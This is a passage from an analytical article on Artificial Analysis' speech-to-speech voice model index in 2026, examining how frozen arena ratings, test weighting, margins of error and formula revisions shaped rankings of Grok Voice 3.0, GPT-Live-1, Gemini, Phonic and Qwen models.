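Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo in the formula when a model first qualifies for publication. This stops the model's score from drifting as votes come in, but later votes can't correct an early rating that was too high or too low.

By November, the live ratings of the three models had moved to 1059, 1027 and 966, while their index scores hadn't changed. With the live ratings, Grok would have led GPT-Live-1 by 4.0 points and Gemini by 4.7, so the freeze didn't create its lead.

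Because of the freeze, new votes are also unlikely to explain GPT-Live-1's rise from 81.5 in mid-September to 83.2 in October. A change of effort setting could explain it, as could a rerun of τ-Voice, since that score averages the three newest runs.

The ratings stayed frozen until December, when Artificial Analysis refitted all the arena results and updated both scores that depend on them, according to *语音到语音基准测试方法论*, a newer Chinese edition of its methodology. That edition also confirms that the index used version 1.0 of τ-Voice until December.

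With the refitted ratings, the December index implies scores on version 2.0 of τ-Voice of about 67% for Grok and 81% for GPT-Live-1. If both models had kept their October ratings, the implied scores would be about 66% and 74%. OpenAI's lead on the newer test is therefore probably nearer 14 points than 8.

### Where the lead came from

Grok scored 8.4 points higher than GPT-Live-1 on reasoning, 7.4 higher on task success and 1.9 higher on preference, but 2.9 lower on τ-Voice. Its net lead was 14.8 points, an average of 3.7 across the four scores.

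The largest of these gaps, on Big Bench Audio, is one of the least useful to a business choosing a phone agent, because scores on that test are close to the maximum and GPT-Live-1 may not have handed the puzzles to Astra. Grok's overall lead would have been 2.3 points if GPT-Live-1 had matched the 95.8% that OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored on the test, and 1.6 points if it had matched Grok's score.

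Grok gained 7.6 points over Gemini on preference, 5.7 on task success, 3.0 on τ-Voice and 0.8 on reasoning. More than three quarters of that lead comes from the two arena scores, preference and task success, which are based on the same phone calls. Anything odd about those calls, such as an unusual mix of scenarios, could affect both scores.

Equal weights also don't give the tests equal influence on the ranking. Among the 20 models with an index score in November, τ-Voice results ran from 15.1% to 79.9%, a range of 65 points, while the other three scores each had a range of 35 to 40 points. A test that spreads models out more has more effect on their order, so τ-Voice has had the most influence on the overall ranking, even though it wasn't what separated Grok from GPT-Live-1.

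### Other ways to weight the tests

Two earlier Artificial Analysis formulas both included Full Duplex Bench. The table shows the October scores combined under each of those formulas and in two other ways that a buyer might reasonably prefer.

| Tests, equally weighted | Grok Voice 3.0 | GPT-Live-1 | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| October formula | 86.9 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| First formula: reasoning, τ-Voice, Full Duplex Bench | 89.0 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
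| Second formula: the same three plus Arena Score | 87.4 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| τ-Voice and task success only | 83.2 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| October formula without reasoning | 83.0 | 80.9 | 77.5 |

Grok comes first in every row. It leads GPT-Live-1 by 3.7 points under the October formula and by 2.1 to 2.5 points in the other rows. Artificial Analysis settled on the October formula before Grok Voice 3.0 came out, so there is no reason to think it chose the weights to suit this model.

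No weighting of these tests could put Gemini ahead, because Grok scored higher on all of them. GPT-Live-1 could overtake Grok if τ-Voice counted for enough. Grok's average lead on the other three October scores is 5.9 points, and it trails by 2.9 on τ-Voice. If τ-Voice has weight w and the others share the rest equally, the two models tie when:

2.9 × w = 5.9 × (1 − w)

This gives w = 0.67, so GPT-Live-1 wins only if τ-Voice makes up more than about two thirds of the total. That would be a strange weighting for a general ranking. It might suit an airline whose callers mostly want complicated changes under strict rules, but the airline would then be relying on a τ-Voice gap that could be due to chance.

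### A rough margin of error

Artificial Analysis publishes intervals for the arena results but describes none for the index, so the margin of error here is an estimate. If the errors in the four tests are independent, the margin of error on the overall gap is one quarter of the square root of the sum of the four squared margins.

The number of arena calls the October models had made isn't public, so the table covers two cases. In the first, each model has about 700 calls, as most did in September. In the second, each has 186 calls, 72 of them eligible for task success, the same as Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, a recent addition to Artificial Analysis' September arena leaderboard. The second case may be more realistic, since all three models were new and the index uses early ratings.

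| | Grok's lead over GPT-Live-1 | 95% margin, about 700 calls each | 95% margin, 186 calls each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | +8.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| τ-Voice | −2.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Arena Score | +1.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Task Success Rate | +7.4 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Index | +3.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The lead over Gemini is 4.3 points, and its margins of error, 1.9 and 2.9 points, are almost the same as those for the lead over OpenAI. Both leads are therefore larger than their margins in both cases. The τ-Voice margin is the least certain. Its value of 5 points rests on the assumption that some of the error cancels because both models attempted the same tasks. Using 7.4 points instead, the margin for a single run on separate tasks, raises the wider overall margin only to 3.2 points.

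The lead over OpenAI looks weaker in two cases. If each model had only the minimum 100 calls, the margin of error would be about as large as the lead. Without the reasoning questions, Grok leads GPT-Live-1 by 2.1 points with a margin of error of at least 2.5, so the October results don't show which of the two is better on the three scores that involve phone calls. Grok's lead over Gemini on the same three scores is 5.4 points, which exceeds the margin of error even with 186 calls each.

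The true margins of error may be slightly wider, because preference and task success come from overlapping calls and aren't fully independent. The margins also don't cover differences in how Artificial Analysis set up the models. A higher reasoning effort for Astra, or an instruction to delegate the puzzles, could change GPT-Live-1's score by more than chance would.

### Limits that the tests share

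All the published tasks are in English. Accuracy varied widely between languages in ServiceNow's multilingual test, so the three models could easily rank differently in Japanese.

Three of the four scores also come from customer-service calls, and the arena's calls are short. Nobody in these calls practises a language, asks for advice or talks for an hour. This matters most for GPT-Live-1, because people talk about anything they like in ChatGPT's voice mode.

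Artificial Analysis has two newer, more demanding tests that don't count towards the index. In τ-Banking, the model must find the right policy among 698 documents to help a bank's customer. In τ-Entity, it phones a customer to collect one exact detail, such as an email address or the name of a medicine. Each of the 200 τ-Entity tasks runs three times, once normally, once with heavy noise on the line and once with heavily distorted speech. The model passes a task only if it gets the detail right all three times. If its errors were unrelated, a model that succeeded 90% of the time in each condition would pass 73% of the tasks.

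AI judges mark the reasoning answers and the arena tasks, and they check parts of some τ-Voice calls. Hume, a voice AI company that sells custom evaluations, compared AI judges with trained human raters while building its Real World VoiceEQ benchmark. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), the judges agreed with people most often on questions with clear, checkable answers, such as whether a synthetic voice had pronounced a word correctly, and least often on open-ended ones, such as whether a voice suited an acting role. The index sensibly uses AI judges mostly for checkable questions and leaves the overall impression of a call to human voters.

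Emotional tone is a more serious gap. In June, Martijn Bartelds, Federico Bianchi and James Zou tested four leading voice systems on calls where the speaker's tone contradicted their words. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) reports that all four acted on the words. They ended calls with people who were crying but insisted nothing was wrong, approved bank transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices, and signed up people who were plainly being sarcastic.

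None of the four models was Grok or either of its October rivals, so the result may not apply to them. But one was GPT-Realtime-2, which had topped the first edition of the index a day before the paper's date. A model can evidently rank first without responding to the information that a transcript leaves out, although preserving that information is one of the main arguments for speech-to-speech models. Hume also found that some models with access to the audio still relied mainly on the words. In its example, a bank asks whether a customer recognises a suspicious payment, and a firm "yes" should lead to a different next step from a hesitant one.

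The index doesn't test general knowledge either. The reasoning puzzles contain all the facts needed, and in the service calls the model can find what it needs in its prompt or tools. The index also has no separate score for resistance to misuse. τ-Voice comes closest, since a model that breaks the company's rules to please a caller will usually leave the database in the wrong state, but it doesn't measure how often a fraudster with someone else's details would get through.

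### Whether the arena fixes the problem with benchmarks

In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Li, Held and colleagues tested whether standard audio benchmarks predict which models people prefer. They paid 484 people to speak to pairs of anonymous AI systems and choose the better answer, which produced 7,500 votes on six systems. They compared these votes with the systems' results on 20 existing benchmarks.

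No benchmark had a rank correlation with the votes above 0.33, where 1 means the same order. A combination of benchmark results explained only 30% of the variation in preferences. Only two of the 20 benchmarks had a significant positive relationship with the votes, and one of those tested guessing the speaker's age, on which every model did worse than chance. GPT-4o did best on the benchmarks, but people preferred a pipeline in which Whisper transcribed their speech for a small Llama text model.

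These correlations are imprecise because they cover only six systems. The systems also replied in text, so their voices and timing did not affect the results. Still, the pattern is much the same among the newer models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Across the 20 models with an index score in November, the preference rating had a correlation of about 0.13 with Big Bench Audio and about 0.25 with τ-Voice. Some of those entries are the same model at different settings, but neither test seems to be a good substitute for asking people which model they prefer.

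Adding the arena partly addresses this objection, because a quarter of the index now measures preferences directly. Its participants talk to the models aloud and hear their replies, which is closer to real use than Li and colleagues' setup.

But arena participants don't choose what to talk about. Li and colleagues let people choose their own topics, and in a sample of 100 requests, half were general knowledge questions, 17% asked for advice, 16% were chat and only 10% asked the system to carry out a task. The arena's scenarios are all service tasks or questions about a business, so its votes are good evidence about which model people prefer as a receptionist, but weaker evidence about which one they would want to talk to at home, where they might value detailed answers more than a quick booking. Detail was the most common reason Li and colleagues' participants gave for their choices, appearing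 in 31% of the sampled explanations.

### Whether one number is enough

Hume argues against overall scores. Its benchmark covers more than 40 voice models and over 60 measures, and Hugging Face reports that no text-to-speech system ranked in the top five for all eight groups of abilities. Hume concludes that no single voice model is best and that buyers should look at each ability separately.

That result concerns systems that read text aloud, and Hume has a commercial interest in detailed testing. But the November index supports the same conclusion for speech-to-speech models, because a different model led on each of the four parts.

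| Part of the index | Leader among indexed models, November 2026 | Leader's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus (99.2%) | 69.5 |
| τ-Voice | Phonic 1 (79.9%) | 87.1 |
| Preference, live rating | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal effort (1089) | 64.2 |
| Task Success Rate | Grok Voice 3.0 (94.8%) | 86.9 |

Two of these four leaders have poor overall scores. Qwen's model was the best at puzzles but among the least liked by callers, and Google's was the best liked but failed a quarter of its tasks. An average is useful for spotting lopsided models, because a model can't reach the high 80s with a serious weakness in any of the four areas. It is less useful for choosing between models a few points apart.

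## How the top of the index changed from June to December 2026

Grok Voice 3.0 led the index for 15 days. Models from five companies held first place from the index's launch in June to early December. Artificial Analysis changed the formula three times in that period, so scores from different rows of the table may not be comparable.

| Date | First | Second | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | GPT-Realtime-2 (High), OpenAI: 77.2 | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0: 75.7 | 1.0 |
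| Early August | Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, Alibaba: 84.1 | Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0: 82.9 | 1.0 |
| 15 September | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, Google: 82.6 | GPT-Live-1 (Astra): 81.5 | 2.0 |
| 14 October | Grok Voice 3.0, SpaceXSI: 86.9 | GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium): 83.2 | 2.0 |
| 29 October | Phonic 1 (High), Phonic: 87.1 | Grok Voice 3.0: 86.9 | 2.0 |
| Early December | Phonic 1.1 (High), Phonic: 90.1 | Phonic 1 (High): 88.9 | 2.1 |

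The sampling error on a gap between two models is roughly 2 points under the June formula and 2 to 3 points under the later ones. Only Grok's 3.7-point lead over second place in October exceeds it. The other leaders might have come second if Artificial Analysis had rerun the tests.

### June to early August

The first version of the index averaged three tests: Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and Full Duplex Bench. At launch, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the best results on two of the three but ranked second overall. It scored 97.1% on Big Bench Audio's reasoning questions and 52.1% on τ-Voice, compared with 39.8% for GPT-Realtime-2 on τ-Voice. Grok also started speaking about a second sooner and cost about a quarter less.

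Grok scored lower than GPT-Realtime-2 on Full Duplex Bench, at about 78% compared with 95.3%. The launch announcement doesn't give Grok's score, so the 78% is inferred from its average of 75.7.

Think Fast 2.0 fixed this weakness in July. Its index score of 82.9 implies about 95% on Full Duplex Bench. Grok gained 7.2 points between the two versions, 5.7 from Full Duplex Bench and 1.5 from τ-Voice, while its reasoning score barely changed.

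It isn't clear whether Think Fast 2.0 ever led the index. Enterprise DNA reported that it topped the benchmark at launch, while Basenor put it second to Alibaba's Qwen model in August. Qwen's score may have appeared a few days after the launch, or the launch comparison may have left Qwen out. Grok beat Qwen on τ-Voice, by 56.5% to 54.6%, but Qwen scored 99.2% on reasoning and 98.4% on Full Duplex Bench.

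### The two August revisions

On 24 August Artificial Analysis announced the Speech Agent Arena, saying that calls with people would reflect real use more closely than the existing tests. Version 1.1 of the index added the participants' preferences as a fourth component, with a weight of 25%. Version 2.0 then replaced Full Duplex Bench with Task Success Rate. Both versions date from August, so version 1.1 probably lasted no more than about a week.

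The version history in Artificial Analysis' methodology doesn't explain the second change. One possible reason is that Full Duplex Bench no longer separated the leading models, since five of the six in the next table score between 95% and 98.4% on it.

The revisions hurt Qwen badly because its first published arena rating was 699, the lowest of the 21 systems on Artificial Analysis' arena leaderboard. The formula converts that rating to an Arena Score of 35.9. The table shows each version of the index applied to the same models, using their first arena results.

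| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 84.1 | 72.0 | 66.9 |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 82.9 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 79.1 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 77.2 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 69.5 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

Qwen fell from first to last among these six models. The arena lowered its score by 12 points, and the switch from Full Duplex Bench to Task Success Rate lowered it by another 5, because Qwen completed only 77.8% of its eligible tasks.

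Most of the other models also lost points, because Arena Scores run lower than scores on the older tests, except τ-Voice. Their drop doesn't mean they had become worse. The top-rated model in August had a rating of 1046, which converts to an Arena Score of only 80.5.

By this calculation, the August revisions moved Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 into first place, 4.4 points ahead of GPT-Realtime-2.1, though no published ranking from late August confirms this. SpaceXSI seems to have gained from those changes, but it lost ground when Artificial Analysis revised the index again in December.

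Qwen's first arena results were probably too low. They came from only 186 calls, and the 95% interval for its task success was 66.9% to 85.8%. By early December its task success had risen to 87.4% and its rating to 844, though part of the rating increase came from the shift in the whole scale.

Qwen's published index score in November was 69.5, which implies a rating of about 775 in the formula. But the formula is supposed to use a frozen rating, and Qwen's first published rating was 699. The November scores of several other older models also imply higher ratings than they had in August, so Artificial Analysis probably updated the frozen ratings at least once during the autumn.

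Even with its better December results, Qwen scores 75.7, almost 10 points behind Grok Voice 3.0. Callers still like it less than most of the other models, and its τ-Voice score, which was competitive in July, is now far below the leaders' scores. The August results made Qwen look weaker than it is, but the earlier formula, which didn't include human callers, didn't show its weakness at all.

### September and October

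Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking took first place on 15 September, the day it was released. Blake puts its lead over GPT-Live-1 at 1.1 points. OpenAI had opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers only five days earlier, so GPT-Live-1 may have led the index briefly before then.

OpenAI probably led the index again when Grok Voice 3.0 came out, since GPT-Live-1 had passed Gemini by then and no model in the launch coverage except Grok scored higher. If so, Grok took first place from OpenAI rather than Google.

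Two weeks later Phonic 1 beat Grok by 0.2 points. The November edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard shows how different the two models are.

| | Phonic 1 (High) | Grok Voice 3.0 | Phonic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 98.9 | 98.5 | +0.4 |
| τ-Voice | 79.9 | 71.6 | +8.3 |
| Arena Score | 77.3 | 82.6 | −5.3 |
| Task Success Rate | 92.3 | 94.8 | −2.5 |
| Index | 87.1 | 86.9 | +0.2 |

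Phonic did better with simulated customers and Grok with human ones. The overall gap was about a tenth of the sampling error, so the two were level. Phonic 1 cost $4.20 per hour of input audio, compared with $4.80 for Grok, and started speaking 0.2 seconds sooner.

Phonic 1 would not have had an index score before the second August revision, because it has no published result on Full Duplex Bench, which both earlier versions of the index required.

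These models also improved quickly on τ-Voice. In June, every model on the index scored below 53%. Four months later, Phonic 1 scored almost 80% on the same version of the test.

### The early December table

Version 2.1 of the index, introduced in December, replaced τ-Voice 1.0 with τ-Voice 2.0 and refitted all the arena results. Artificial Analysis' early December leaderboard gives the new index scores but still seems to list the old τ-Voice results. The τ-Voice 2.0 results in the table are therefore estimates based on each model's index score. The last column shows what the December index would have been with τ-Voice 1.0.

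| Model | Index, early December | τ-Voice, as listed | τ-Voice 2.0, implied | Index with the listed τ-Voice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 90.1 | 82.8% | about 87% | 89.1 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 88.9 | 79.9% | about 85% | 87.5 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 71.6% | about 67% | 86.7 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 84.7 | 75.0% | about 79% | 83.6 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.3 | 74.5% | about 81% | 81.8 |

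The five models rank in the same order with either the listed or the new τ-Voice scores. With the listed scores, Grok would trail Phonic 1.1 by 2.4 points and lead Gemini 4 Live by 3.1. With the new scores, it trails Phonic 1.1 by 4.6 points and leads Gemini 4 Live by 0.8. Phonic 1.1's lead over Grok is now larger than the likely sampling error, unlike Phonic 1's lead in October.

Google's best model was 4.3 points behind Grok in October and 0.8 behind in early December. The new Gemini 4 Live narrowed the gap with a pattern of scores much like Phonic's. It beats Grok by about 13 points on the new τ-Voice, trails it by 12 on Arena Score and by 4 on task success, and is level with it on reasoning.

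A gap of 0.8 points is too small to show that Grok is better. Gemini 4 Live would tie with Grok if its arena rating were 27 points higher than its current 949, and that difference is within the usual margin of error of about 28 points.

### Why Grok's score fell from 86.9 to 85.5

The version history in the newer edition of Artificial Analysis' methodology confirms the December changes to τ-Voice and the arena results, and lists the Big Bench Audio results as unchanged. It doesn't give the effect of each change on each model, but the component scores allow an estimate.

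| Model | Index before | Index after | Effect of τ-Voice | Effect of Arena Score | Effect of task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 87.1 | 88.9 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.2 | 83.3 | +1.5 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 82.6 | 79.1 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 69.5 | 75.7 | +1.3 | +2.5 | +2.4 |

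The effects are in index points and don't always add up exactly because of rounding. They are based on the assumption that the formula uses the ratings on the December leaderboard.

Nearly all of Grok's 1.4-point drop comes from the new version of τ-Voice, on which it scores about 5 percentage points lower than on the old one. Its arena rating fell by only 8 points, and its task success rate stayed at 94.8%. There is no evidence here that SpaceXSI made the model worse.

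GPT-Live-1 gained about 6 percentage points on τ-Voice and lost about as many on Arena Score, so its index score hardly changed.

Phonic 1, GPT-Live-1 and Qwen all scored higher on the new τ-Voice than on the old one, and Eleven Realtime v1 Max, from ElevenLabs, appears to have gained about 10 points. The new version therefore isn't simply harder, though GPT-Realtime-2.1 seems to have lost about 10 points. Artificial Analysis changed the tasks, the simulated caller and the caller's voices at the same time, so the published scores can't show which of these changes lowered Grok's score.

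The change in the mix of tasks is one possible explanation. Airline calls made up 50 of the 278 tasks in the old version, or 18%, and count for a third of the new score. If Grok is weaker at changing flights than at retail or telecom requests, this alone would lower its result. The leaderboard's chart of scores by type of business could settle the question. GPT-Live-1's gain may instead come from its extra instructions to delegate.

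### Comparing scores across versions

Index scores from before and after each revision aren't comparable. GPT-Realtime-2's score fell from 77.2 in June to 73.6 in November and 72.5 in December. However, its listed results on the reasoning questions and the old τ-Voice were the same in November and December, and they still reproduce its June score.

The top published score fell from 84.1 in August, when Qwen led, to 82.6 in September, when Gemini led. The drop disappears when all the scores are calculated with the June formula.

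| Model | Published index score when new or leading | Score under the June formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 84.7 | 89.3 |

The published scores also understate Grok's own progress. They rise 11.2 points from Think Fast 1.0 in June to Grok Voice 3.0 in October, but the gain is 13.3 points under the June formula.

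If Gemini 4 Live's listed τ-Voice score of 75.0% comes from the old version of the test, the June formula would put Gemini 0.3 points ahead of Grok, a difference far too small to matter. Gemini does better under the June formula because that formula leaves out the arena, where callers clearly prefer Grok.
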